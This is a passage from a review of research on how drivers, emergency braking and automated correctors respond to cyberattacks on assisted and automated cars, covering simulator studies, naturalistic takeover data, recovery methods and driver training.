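Their participants had also practised one silent failure before meeting six in a single drive. A driver on an ordinary commute has no such reason to be suspicious. Another level 2 simulator experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), included a silent failure in every automated drive, with the car heading for a motorcycle. Participants were told in advance that the system "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions" and that they would have to intervene.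 Such instructions let researchers study how people intervene, but the results leave out much of the time an unsuspecting driver would need to notice the failure.

### Evidence that an alarm may matter less than expected

*Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) reports a contrary result from a direct comparison of silent failures with failures that triggered a takeover request. The 64 participants used level 2 automation in a line of three vehicles at 65 mph (105 km/h), one second behind the vehicle in front. That vehicle either braked or changed lanes and revealed a stalled car. Half of the participants got a request with sound and a visual signal, and half got no request.

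The silent failures did not significantly lengthen takeover time or reduce the smallest time to collision afterwards, even though participants had learned in training to expect a request to intervene when the system reached a limit. The urgency of the scene had a much clearer effect.

This is evidence that a driver without an alarm is not helpless, but it has limits. The median takeover time was longer without an alarm in every condition, so the study may have missed a modest effect. The researchers had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they call the findings a best case. They also excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash. The response was worst in those drives, so excluding them could hide a difference between the two groups.

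The kind of failure probably explains more than any of this. When a vehicle one second ahead brakes hard, a driver who is looking at it can see the danger, so a chime adds little. In the bend, the only clue was the path of the driver's own car. A dirty-road patch resembles the bend, so the finding on alarms probably doesn't apply to it. False data in adaptive cruise control falls between the two, because the driver can see the vehicle ahead, but it grows larger only gradually.

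### Cyberattacks in driving simulators

A few experiments have tested drivers with events presented as attacks or modelled on them. In *Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses during cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi put 20 people in a level 2 simulator at Colorado State University through four attacks each, two on the car and two on the infrastructure around it. Most participants noticed the attacks, but only about half took over, and in one of the four attacks nobody did.

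So noticing an attack does not guarantee a takeover. People were more likely to take over when they knew what would follow, for instance when the car failed to stop at a stop sign or when something blocked their view. In the other cases they may have seen something odd, judged that the car was coping and waited. Waiting a moment can be reasonable at level 2, but in a fast sideways drift the driver has only that moment to act. Aliebrahimi also questioned participants about the situation during the drives, which may have made them more observant.

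Two papers describe what appears to be a single experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with 32 drivers aged 18 to 26. The cars had no driving automation, so the results are a level 0 baseline. Every participant faced three attacks in the same order. First a siren sounded with no emergency vehicle in sight, then a beep sounded and warning lights came on, and finally the experimenter made the car weave between lanes.

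Only the weaving led drivers to make large movements of the steering wheel. *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25 of the 32 drivers did so. Drivers rarely slammed on the brakes. *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers generally slowed down when the car changed lanes by itself, but not after the siren or the dashboard lights.

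Many drivers responded to the false siren by checking the rear-view mirror, as they would on the road. This was sensible, but it took their eyes off the road ahead. An attacker could in principle combine this kind of distraction with a steering error, though these experiments did not test this.

Half of the participants also received a spoken and visual warning about five seconds after each attack began. They read the warnings but did not necessarily act on them. For the steering errors in the worked example, five seconds is more than twice the time the car takes to reach the line.

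We can learn little about reaction times from this experiment. For the lane changes, the researchers counted only pulling over as a first reaction, whereas for the siren and the dashboard lights even a glance at a mirror counted. The lane changes also always came last, after participants had had two strange drives.

### Looking away at level 3

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) tested 38 people, one of whom dropped out, in a level 3 simulator at Coventry University. Participants did a word search on paper while the car drove itself along a motorway. They could take over whenever they liked, but the car never prompted them to.

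In one drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's displays while the car overtook another vehicle. In another, a ransomware message filled the central screen as the car began to overtake. The message addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin for personal data they had entered earlier.

Six people took over after the missing turn signals and nine after the ransomware, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody took over in the drive where nothing failed. The paper reports that 81 per cent left the car to drive after the missing signals and 73 per cent after the ransomware. Only one of the six who took over in the first case said they had noticed the missing signals. The other five must have had another reason, possibly unease about the overtaking itself.

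The ransomware did disturb people, and significantly fewer returned to their word search after it (24) than after the missing signals (32). Some may have spent the time reading the message and tapping the screen, which could keep them from noticing that the car was about to leave its lane.

One participant took over after seeing the ransomware and crashed 4.02 seconds after the message appeared. The automation drove correctly throughout both failures, so the safest response in this experiment was to leave it on, although no driver could have known that. One crash is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows that an attack on a screen can cause a crash without interfering with the steering.

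The car never moved wrongly in the study, so we can't tell from it how many level 3 users would catch a false lane. Payre and colleagues suggest that drivers will take over if the automation fails, but they did not test this. It looks doubtful for fast errors, because someone who looks up from a word search once every ten seconds has only about a one-in-five chance of looking up during a 1.9-second drift, and even that glance might come too late to help. A jolt could make the person look up sooner, but a smooth drift might not.

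### Obvious and subtle attacks

The attacks in these simulators range from a missing symbol to a car that swerves across the road. The level of automation and the measures differ, so the table shows a pattern and not a ranking:

| Event | Level | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Missing turn signals (Payre and colleagues) | 3 | Six took over, and one of them had noticed the fault |
| Ransomware on the screen (Payre and colleagues) | 3 | Nine took over, and fewer returned to their word search |
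| Siren or dashboard lights (Parker and colleagues) | 0 | Many checked mirrors after the siren; none made large steering movements |
| Forced lane changes (Parker and colleagues) | 0 | 25 of 32 made large steering movements |
| Four attacks on car or infrastructure (Aliebrahimi) | 2 | Most noticed, about half took over, and nobody did in one attack |

Drivers react most strongly when the car moves in a clearly abnormal way. Symbols and messages attract their attention but seldom prompt them to take over, and drivers hardly notice when a symbol is missing.

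An error between an abrupt swerve and a very slow drift may be especially hard for drivers to catch. The car moves gently enough to pass for normal driving but still reaches the lane line in about two seconds, as with the 0.5 m/s² drift in the worked example. None of the simulator studies of cyberattacks described here tested this kind of error.

### Takeovers on real roads

Simulator studies don't settle how drivers behave on ordinary trips, when nobody is watching and the consequences are real. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 15,659 recordings of moments when driver assistance switched off and the driver resumed control. The recordings come from 327 drivers and 22 makes of car. All the cars carried a Comma.ai device running OpenPilot, but in many of them the device only recorded while the carmaker's own system drove. Each 20-second recording combines video of the road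 with data from the car.

The typical takeover was undramatic. The car's median distance from the centre of its lane was 0.158 metres, and the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds when it was closing on a vehicle ahead. Drivers braked first in 39.6 per cent of cases and steered first in 25.3 per cent.

Many of these takeovers had nothing to do with errors. People also switch the system off to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. A car that is driving properly should be close to the lane centre, so a small offset does not show that drivers catch errors early.

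The researchers classed 285 cases, or 1.8 per cent, as critical because the time to collision was under 3 seconds or the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. In 59.3 per cent of these, a clue to the danger, typically brake lights or a slow vehicle, was visible at least 3 seconds before the driver intervened. If drivers had used those clues, they would have had more than 2.5 seconds to react in most of the critical cases.

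The drivers may not have seen these clues. The researchers found them by giving a vision-language model still images from 5, 3 and 1 seconds before the intervention, along with distance and speed measurements, and prompting it to look for early signs of the critical event. Because the prompt revealed that a critical event was coming, the model may have picked out hints that a driver would have had no reason to single out. They had the model repeat each analysis three times and reconcile the answers, which removes some random errors but not a bias common to all the runs.

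The share of cases with early clues depended on the cause:

| Main cause | Critical cases | Clue visible at least 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Other traffic | 223 | 63.7% |
| Faded markings, roadworks and similar | 38 | 47.4% |
| Glare, darkness, wet roads and similar | 24 | 37.5% |

Faded markings and roadworks are the closest natural equivalent to a false lane. The model detected an early clue in slightly less than half of these cases. Drivers also steered much more sharply than in traffic, at a median rate of 72 degrees per second compared with 16. This suggests that drivers corrected late, but there were only 38 cases, and roadworks sometimes require sharp steering anyway.

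The selection of critical cases matters even more for attacks on steering. The researchers chose them using only the distance to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, because they considered sideways deviations hard to judge without knowing the surroundings. A car that drifted over a lane line on an empty road would not be among the 285. The data are therefore better evidence about errors in adaptive cruise control than about the dirty-road patch.

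None of the recordings is known to involve an attack. An attacker might remove the early clue or make it meaningless to a person. If someone falsifies the distance reading inside the car, brake lights stay visible, so a driver could still use them. But with a dirty-road patch, the only early clue is the patch itself, and most people in the earlier surveys did not expect it to mislead the car.

The drivers were also not representative of the public. Many had installed the device themselves and volunteered their recordings, and ten drivers supplied 40.4 per cent of the recordings. Such enthusiasts may know the system's weaknesses better than most owners do, or trust it more.

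*ADAS-TO* also contains only moments when the assistance switched off. If a driver never noticed the error and the system stayed on, the dataset has no record of it. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to study how drivers stepped in, but not to measure how often they failed to.

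## Recovering from an attack: driver, emergency braking and automated correction

A driver who has just taken the wheel of an attacked car may find it already crossing a lane line or closing fast on the vehicle ahead. The car remains in danger after the takeover until the driver or an automated system corrects its path and speed.

### When a car has recovered

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, define recovery as a process that starts when a system's physical state fails a target condition and ends when the state meets it. Their example is a car parked on the hard shoulder. If the shoulder lies 9 to 10 metres from the middle of the road, the car has recovered when its sideways position is within that range and its speed is zero.

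The definition of recovery covers only the car's position and movement. A car can therefore recover while malicious code is still running, and deleting the code is not recovery if the car is still drifting.

Lu and colleagues treat continuing to meet the condition as optional, but it is essential for a car in traffic. A car that swings back too hard from the left lane line passes through the centre of its lane on the way to the right lane line, so it briefly meets the condition without being safe.

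The safety of a recovery also depends on its intended end state. A driver usually wants to continue in the lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while an automated system may aim for a standstill, as in a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Stopping in a motorway lane avoids hitting the vehicle ahead but exposes the car to traffic from behind.

Takeover time ends roughly when the driver's part in recovery begins, so researchers need other measures to assess what happens next. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) recommends measuring the hardest braking, the time to collision and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

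### What can go wrong once the driver has control

Recovery can start very late even without an attack. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving their lane. The driver then needs to make a large correction immediately, which is easy to overdo.

If we ignore tyre slip, a car's sideways acceleration at a given steering angle rises with the square of its speed, so the same turn of the wheel produces about 56 per cent more sideways acceleration at 100 km/h than at 80 km/h. If false distance data has made the car speed up, a driver who last steered at the lower speed may turn the wheel too far.

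In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), researchers imitated such a change by altering how far the front wheels turned for a given movement of the steering wheel. The 22 drivers drove on a test track (Kubota, 2016). One of the researchers told Popular Science (*New study*) that with more sensitive steering, drivers overshot their first big manoeuvre and made many more steering oscillations. After the researchers restored the original steering, the same drivers turned the wheel too little, Ben-Gurion University reports. Knowing about the change did not prevent these errors, because people adjust such movements through practice. Drivers needed no time to adjust when only the force needed to turn the wheel had changed.

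The test car was a research vehicle, and *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016) notes that the experiment covered one specific kind of handover. The researchers changed the steering but not the speed, so the results apply only indirectly to a car that has sped up under attack.

A gradual handover might reduce overcorrection. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) compares an abrupt switch to manual steering with a gradual transfer based on how well the person is driving. The gradual version roughly halved the range of the driver's steering inputs in a lane change and a double lane change, but these figures come from a single participant. In an attack, the method could do harm because the automation keeps partial control during the transition. The driver would have to overcome the false steering as well as correct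 its effects.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite an earlier study in which some drivers braked but could not manage any other action to avoid a collision. Braking is usually right when the car has misjudged the gap ahead, but it helps much less when the car is steering out of its lane. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds to stop, while the dirty-road patch puts a car on the lane line in about 0.9 seconds.

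A driver who has regained control of the car can also lose it again by switching the automation back on. A patch on the road stops working once the car has passed it, but a pattern on the back of a lorry lasts for as long as the car follows that lorry, and false data from inside the car's network may last for the whole journey. The driver cannot easily tell which attack caused the trouble, so the safest choice is to leave the automation off until someone has checked the car.

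### How long steering takes to settle

Even after an ordinary handover, drivers steer unsteadily for a while. Researchers disagree about how long, mainly because they define "steady" differently.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 drivers in a level 3 motorway simulator. The automation switched off either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds after it switched off. The number then rose sharply and levelled off after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers did better overall when the automation switched off at regular intervals. When it switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

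Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, object that Merat and colleagues identified the levelling-off largely by eye. Melnicuk's team instead fitted a line to the data second by second and took the point of best fit as the end of the unsteady period. Their 38 drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty during the automated part of the drive and had a 10-second countdown before each handover.

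Gruden and colleagues had 58 drivers play a puzzle game on a phone in a city simulator and gave them a five-second warning. They analysed 704 takeovers and treated a measure as stable once it no longer differed significantly from later readings. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control.

| Study | What had to settle | Time after the handover |
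|---|---|---|
| Gruden and colleagues | Variation in steering angle | 8 s |
| Gruden and colleagues | Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Melnicuk and colleagues | Average lane position, after an easy task | 13 s |
| Melnicuk and colleagues | Average lane position, after a hard task | 22 s |
| Kim and colleagues | The driver's own feeling of being stable | 11.5 to 28.7 s on average |
| Merat and colleagues | Lane position and steering corrections | 35 to 40 s |

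Differences in method explain part of this spread. The last period that Gruden and colleagues examined began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have found a settling time of 20 or 40 seconds. Melnicuk and colleagues discarded the first 10 seconds of lane-position data, so their result could not have been under 10 seconds. They did this to remove the correction people make when they grip the wheel, but that correction is the part that matters most in an attack.

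A car that wanders by 20 centimetres stays well inside a motorway lane, so unsteady driving is not always dangerous. But Gruden and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane, for more than five minutes after taking over.

Gruden and colleagues argue that a warning should leave drivers time both to react and to settle. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds plus their shortest settling time for steering comes to 10.7 seconds, slightly more than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 guarantees in most cases. None of these experiments involved an attack, and in Merat and colleagues' study the car was driving properly when the automation handed over control. Drivers could do little for 10 seconds without consequence because the car was already in its lane, but an attacked car would probably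 have left its lane by then.

### The driver, emergency braking and a learned corrector

Chen and colleagues tested the possible rescuers against one another in the OpenPilot study for which they built their accumulated-error detector. In their simulations, the car approaches slower traffic at 50 mph (80 km/h) from 60 or 230 metres away. In the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead:

- holds its speed at 30 mph;
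- speeds up from 30 to 40 mph;
- slows down from 40 to 30 mph;
- brakes suddenly to a stop;
- holds its speed while another vehicle cuts in from the next lane;
- changes lanes and reveals another vehicle in front of it.

The researchers altered the output of the perception software directly, instead of putting pictures of patches in front of the camera. They changed it by amounts that earlier studies had achieved with patches. In the distance attack, the software overestimates the gap by 10 metres at first and by 38 metres once the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres, so it measures a real gap of 20 metres as 58 metres. In the steering attack, a 3 per cent error in the curvature of the planned path turns the steering by up to 10 degrees. The mixed attack combines the two.

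Each combination of interventions was tested in 360 runs, 120 for each type of attack. An accident meant hitting the vehicle ahead, leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. Without any intervention, every attacked run ended in an accident.

The simulated driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. After a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or a similar sign of danger ahead, the driver brakes hard and holds the steering wheel still. After a lane departure warning, or when the car comes within half a metre of a lane line, the driver steers back to the centre of the lane.

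Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works in three stages as the time to collision falls. At 50 mph, it applies 90 per cent of full braking at 5.9 seconds, 95 per cent at 3.9 seconds and full braking at 2.3 seconds. The researchers tested AEB both with its own sensor, unaffected by the attack, and with the same false data as the cruise control, because cars differ in whether the two systems share data. Some cars switch AEB off while driver assistance is on.

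The learned corrector is the accumulated-error detector's second model, a small neural network that takes over from OpenPilot when the detector raises an alarm.

| Rescuer | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| AEB using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Learned corrector | 33% | 40% | 23% |

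The percentages are the share of accidents each intervention prevented. The clearest result comes from the distance attack, where AEB prevented every accident when it used its own sensor but fewer than one in five when it used the false data. With its own sensor, AEB also prevented far more accidents than a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds.

AEB prevented about 40 per cent of the lane departures in the steering attack, although it was not designed to do so. In these cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, and AEB stopped it before it could leave the lane. AEB worked about equally well with either sensor, because the steering attack does not alter the distance data. This protection depends on traffic, since nothing would have triggered the brakes on an empty road.

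In the distance attack, the corrector slowed the car well enough to cut collisions with the vehicle ahead from 82.5 to 1.7 per cent of runs. But it steered badly, and lane departures rose from 17.5 to 65.8 per cent.

### How much a faster driver helps

The researchers repeated the driver-only tests with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds:

| Reaction time | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
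|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

Reaction time matters most in the steering attack. A driver who reacts in 1.0 second prevents 77.5 per cent of accidents, while one who takes 3.5 seconds prevents 40 per cent. More than half of that drop occurs between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Few drivers could count on reacting in 1.0 second, since level 2 drivers took 1.27 seconds on average even in the crosswind experiment.

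Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Even if the 120 runs were independent, a result near 50 per cent could vary by about 9 percentage points either way. The runs were ten repeats of each of 12 set-ups, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Chance probably explains why a driver with a 3.0-second reaction time appears to do better against steering attacks than one with a 2.5-second reaction time.

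### When the driver and emergency braking conflict

Adding automatic emergency braking (AEB) to the driver's intervention sometimes prevented fewer accidents. Against mixed attacks, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but the driver and AEB together prevented only 50 to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the order of priority they used, in which AEB overrides the driver. Most accidents in the mixed attack were lane departures, where the driver's steering would have helped more than braking.

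Physics makes such a conflict plausible even if the driver can still turn the wheel, because tyres share their grip between braking and steering. If a tyre can provide 9 m/s² in total and braking uses a share of it, what remains for steering is:

sideways acceleration = √(9² − braking²)

Braking with 90 per cent of the grip leaves 3.9 m/s² for steering, 95 per cent leaves 2.8, and full braking leaves none. Anti-lock brakes preserve some steering, but a car in an emergency stop can't turn as sharply as one that is coasting.

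However, Chen and colleagues' own figures do not show that AEB caused the drop. Every test that combined the driver with AEB also included a third mechanism, a firmware check that blocks commands outside set limits, such as acceleration above 2 m/s². The driver and this check without AEB did even worse:

| Rescuers | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
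| Driver and check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, check and AEB using the false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, check and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

In the mixed attack, the result fell from 69 per cent with the driver alone to 38 per cent when the researchers added the check. Adding AEB to the driver and check then improved it. The high driver-only result doesn't look like a fluke, since the runs with reaction times of 1.0 to 2.0 seconds gave 68 to 71 per cent. It is unclear why the check did so much harm, because it made little difference in the other two attacks and had the lowest priority. Researchers would have to test the driver and AEB without the check to measure the conflict between them properly.

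Designers have to decide whether the driver or automatic emergency braking (AEB) takes priority when their inputs conflict. If AEB always takes priority, an attacker who creates a phantom obstacle can stop the car and the driver can't prevent it. But if the driver can always override AEB, a panicked press on the accelerator can cancel braking that the car needs. Letting AEB control the brakes while the driver steers avoids some of these conflicts, but hard braking still makes steering less effective.

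A very slippery road makes recovery harder still. With the driver, the check and an AEB system that used the false data all in place, halving the road's grip barely changed the results. Cutting the grip by three quarters, as on ice, reduced the share of accidents prevented from 47 to 18 per cent for steering attacks, but only from 51 to 43 per cent for distance attacks.

### How far to trust the comparison

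The driver in these runs is a fixed rule. It always notices the listed signs, never looks away and never oversteers, so the runs leave out the mistakes real drivers make after a takeover. It also waits the full reaction time, even if a person would feel the car pull and respond sooner. These simplifications bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

The driver's 48 per cent success against steering attacks also suggests that the attack was fairly gentle. With the dirty-road patch, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would have been too late almost every time. Chen and colleagues' attack may have moved the car more slowly, or the driver may have been braking for the vehicle ahead before the drift became serious.

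The corrector did poorly even with clean data, so its failure reflects its driving ability more than the effect of attacks on its inputs. Chen and colleagues built it as a simple baseline, and a better corrector might outperform both the driver and AEB.

Even without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs across all six scenarios, including 10 of the 20 in which the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. In attacked runs, it also stopped detecting the vehicle ahead once it was within about 2 metres, and accelerated into it. Any intervention in these tests therefore had to compensate for OpenPilot's ordinary weaknesses as well as the attack.

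The definition of an accident favours AEB because it includes only lane departures and collisions ahead or to the side. A car that stops in a motorway lane therefore counts as having avoided an accident, regardless of the traffic behind it. Some of those runs would be failures under a stricter definition of recovery.

Some of the published numbers contain errors. For the driver alone in the distance attack, the rates of collisions, lane departures and prevented accidents add up to 92 per cent. Changing the collision rate from 51.17 to 59.17 per cent would bring the total to 100, so this is probably a typing error that does not affect the 40 per cent figure. Other figures, such as the corrector's 23.08 per cent in the mixed attack, are impossible with 120 runs, so some runs may be missing. Neither problem casts doubt on the large gap between AEB with clean data and AEB with false data, but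 they are a reason not to rank rescuers whose results differ by a few points.

### Recovery without the driver

Most automated recovery methods isolate the suspect sensor, estimate what it should be measuring, and use the estimate to control the vehicle. In the journals and conferences they searched, Lu and colleagues found 30 papers on recovery published from 2014 to 2023, far fewer than on detecting attacks.

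Isolating a sensor is simple if another one measures the same thing. Suppose a car's camera measures a distance of 45 metres, its radar measures 30, and the car uses the average, 37.5. If there is good reason to distrust the camera, the car can use only the radar's figure, and the ordinary cruise control then slows the car. Lu and colleagues call this shallow recovery, because the same controller continues with corrected inputs. In deep recovery, the system switches to a separate controller built for recovery.

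Without a second sensor, the system can calculate the vehicle's state from a model of how it moves:

next state = A × current state + B × command

The state includes position, direction and speed. A describes how the vehicle would move without control inputs, and B describes how it responds to steering, throttle and brakes. The system repeats the calculation at every step, so small errors build up. If the estimated direction is wrong by half a degree, a car at 90 km/h drifts about 22 centimetres sideways every second without the system detecting it. It reaches a motorway lane line 0.735 metres away in 3.4 seconds, which might be just long enough for an average driver to take over.

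The calculation also needs a trustworthy starting point. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) distinguishes methods that replace an attacked sensor with a simulated one from methods that return to a state stored before the attack. That state must predate the attack, not just the alarm, because if detection takes half a second, everything recorded in that half second is suspect.

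That paper's own method, DeLorean, first identifies which sensors are under attack and then isolates only those. Two earlier methods based on simulated sensors could not handle attacks on several sensors at once. Others treated every sensor as compromised, even when the attacker had reached only one. If only the camera were under attack, a car using such a method would lose its radar as well.

A dedicated recovery controller can weigh a quick return against a gentle one. One common type, the linear quadratic regulator, chooses the commands that keep the following total as low as possible:

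cost = q × (distance from target)² + r × (size of command)²

A large q returns the car to its lane quickly but with sharp steering, while a large r makes the steering smoother but keeps the car out of its lane for longer. A driver who grabs the wheel faces the same trade-off and has no time to calculate.

Later work suggests that safe recovery requires more than a good estimate of the vehicle's state. In tests reported in *SpecGuard* (2024), vehicles that combined a reconstructed state with their original controller still failed to recover safely. The controller had been designed for accurate measurements, but the reconstructed state still contained some error from the attack. *SpecGuard* trains a new controller under simulated attacks so that it learns to follow the vehicle's safety rules despite this error.

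DeLorean and *SpecGuard* are methods for robotic vehicles, a group that includes drones and small rovers. Chen and colleagues write that learned recovery has made significant progress on drones but remains relatively unexplored on cars, and that nobody had yet evaluated such methods on commercial driver assistance. They ran their own corrector with real driver-assistance software, but only in a simulator. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in such systems, calls reliable performance under attack a major research challenge for autonomous vehicles.

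Results from drones may not apply to cars. A drone in open air can often recover if it knows its own position and movement. A car must also know where the lane goes, and a model of the car contains no information about the road. If the camera was the only source for the lane lines, the car can steer by the last trustworthy image for a short distance, but then it needs a map, a vehicle ahead to follow, or a driver.

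Better estimates also don't help if the attacker changes the commands after the controller sends them, because even a perfect correction would never reach the wheels. The car would need a separate, protected route to its steering and brakes, or a driver strong enough to override the false command.

Stopping is the simplest recovery, but it may depend on the sensors affected by the attack. A car that brakes in a straight line needs little information about the road, though it may end up stationary in traffic. To reach the hard shoulder, the car has to find the lane boundary and check for other vehicles, and a false lane could make it stop in the wrong place.

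## How drivers and automated systems adapt to attacks

Engineers choose an automated recovery method before any attack, so an attacker can look for a case they did not plan for. In such a case, the car is safe only if the driver or the software adapts. Adapting can mean making sense of something new while it is happening (within an event) or doing better the next time (between events).

### Making sense of a strange scene

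A driver at a defaced stop sign has other evidence that they must stop, such as the sign's octagonal shape, the stop line and the crossing traffic. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) argues that someone who knows only Austrian signs will understand a German one at first sight, but that a neural network probably would not. The paper gives this as a reason for testing networks and did not test people, but the claim about people matches most drivers' experience abroad.

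Context also helps drivers decide whether to act. In Aliebrahimi's simulator study, people took over more often when they could foresee the result. *Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses* also links cybersecurity knowledge to better situation awareness, although only 20 people took part.

An automated system can use context only in ways its designers have provided for. If its map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when the camera doesn't detect the sign. Radar measurements can contradict a false distance estimate, and some production cars remember signs that the camera no longer detects. But a map may lack a sign that went up yesterday, and a car that remembers signs will remember false ones as well as real ones.

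Because vision-language models learn from text and images on many subjects, they may use context more as people do. GPT-4o was still vulnerable to the misleading printed signs, however, and if a system uses more of the scene, an attacker has more things to falsify.

### People and models on the same images

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes images designed to make software detect a sign where a person would not. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent took the paper's images for normal signs. By contrast, 68 per cent of people identified an older type of attack image, which contained the word "STOP", as a stop sign. The paper concludes that people recognise signs mainly by their text.

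People can therefore make the same mistake as the software. If a car braked for the image with the lettering, most supervising drivers would also see a stop sign and have no reason to intervene. The other images might not look suspicious either, since 41 per cent of participants thought they could appear in daily life.

*Can you hear me now?* (2020) suggests that some of the apparent gap between people and machines may also come from how researchers compare them, including what they ask people. Earlier work on handwritten digits, for example, had concluded that people could not perceive the alterations that fooled a neural network, because they still named the original digit. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) showed people 100 such digits and asked which digit they thought the machine had seen. It found that 89 per cent of participants did better than chance.

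This seems to conflict with the surveys in which people expected a car's AI to read altered signs. But the people looking at digits were asked about a machine's mistake, while survey respondents would have had to suspect one themselves. Results that are better than chance can also be only slightly better. People may be able to work out how a machine went wrong once they have a reason to think about it, and training could give them that reason. However, none of these experiments involved driving.

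### The truck experiment

The best evidence from a real road comes from a study in which a truck's instrument panel showed false readings. *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) gives the fullest account of this study, which also produced the reaction times in *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*. Fifty people each drove a truck in the 26,000 lb (11.8 tonne) class along the same route. At a set point, the speedometer and the engine-speed dial fell to zero, all the warning lights came on, including a red "Stop" light, and an alarm beeped twice a second. The steering, brakes and engine still worked. The attack lasted 60 seconds, or until the driver had stopped.

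One group received no warning. The researchers told a second group that an attack was possible, and gave a third group the same warning and a three-step protocol: check your surroundings, slow down and pull over. Across the three groups, 19 participants were professionals, such as truck drivers and firefighters, and 31 had only an ordinary licence.

| Before the drive | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average distance driven during the attack (ordinary / professional) | Average reaction time |
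|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 828 m / 520 m | 30.3 s |
| Warning | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 674 m / 312 m | 16.1 s |
| Warning and protocol | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 224 m / 254 m | 7.5 s |

Ten of the 11 ordinary drivers without a warning kept going for the full minute, although Lanigan had expected nearly everyone to stop. They may have taken the failure for a temporary glitch. Most of the professionals stopped even though nobody had mentioned cyberattacks to them, which suggests that their training for ordinary breakdowns carried over to an attack. They may also have been more used to trucks.

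The warning and protocol together cut the average reaction time by 22.8 seconds (confidence interval 7.8 to 37.8 seconds), a large effect of about 1.3 within-group standard deviations. Adding the protocol to the warning accounted for 8.6 seconds of this, which could be chance (p = 0.366). The protocol had a much clearer effect on stopping, raising the share of ordinary drivers who stopped from 30 to 100 per cent.

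These reaction times cannot be compared with takeover times because Lanigan measured how long drivers took to lift their foot fully off the accelerator, and recorded 60 seconds for anyone who never did.

The perfect stopping rate is also easy to explain, because the researchers told people to pull over and then measured whether they did, with a researcher in the passenger seat. They filled the no-warning group first, so assignment was not fully random. All the drivers faced the same attack on the day they received the instructions, so Lanigan did not test whether the benefit lasted or extended to other attacks.

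### Training that goes beyond a warning

*A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems* (Wang, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes the training used in the Massachusetts experiment, in which drivers faced a false siren, false dashboard lights and forced lane changes. Half of the 32 drivers first spent 10 to 15 minutes on a slide presentation about cyberattacks. They then said what they would do in five situations, and the experimenter corrected wrong answers. In this approach, called 3M training, people make mistakes, learn how to limit the consequences and practise until they get it right.

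The table shows how much the average speed fell after each attack:

| Attack | Untrained drivers | Trained drivers | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False siren | 7.6 mph | 12.9 mph | 0.07 |
| Dashboard lights | 0.9 mph | 6.3 mph | 0.03 |
| Forced lane changes | 9.8 mph | 14.7 mph | 0.29 |

Trained drivers slowed by about 5 mph (8 km/h) more in all three attacks, but only the result for the dashboard lights was statistically significant. Since the differences were similar, the experiment may have been too small to confirm an effect in the other two.

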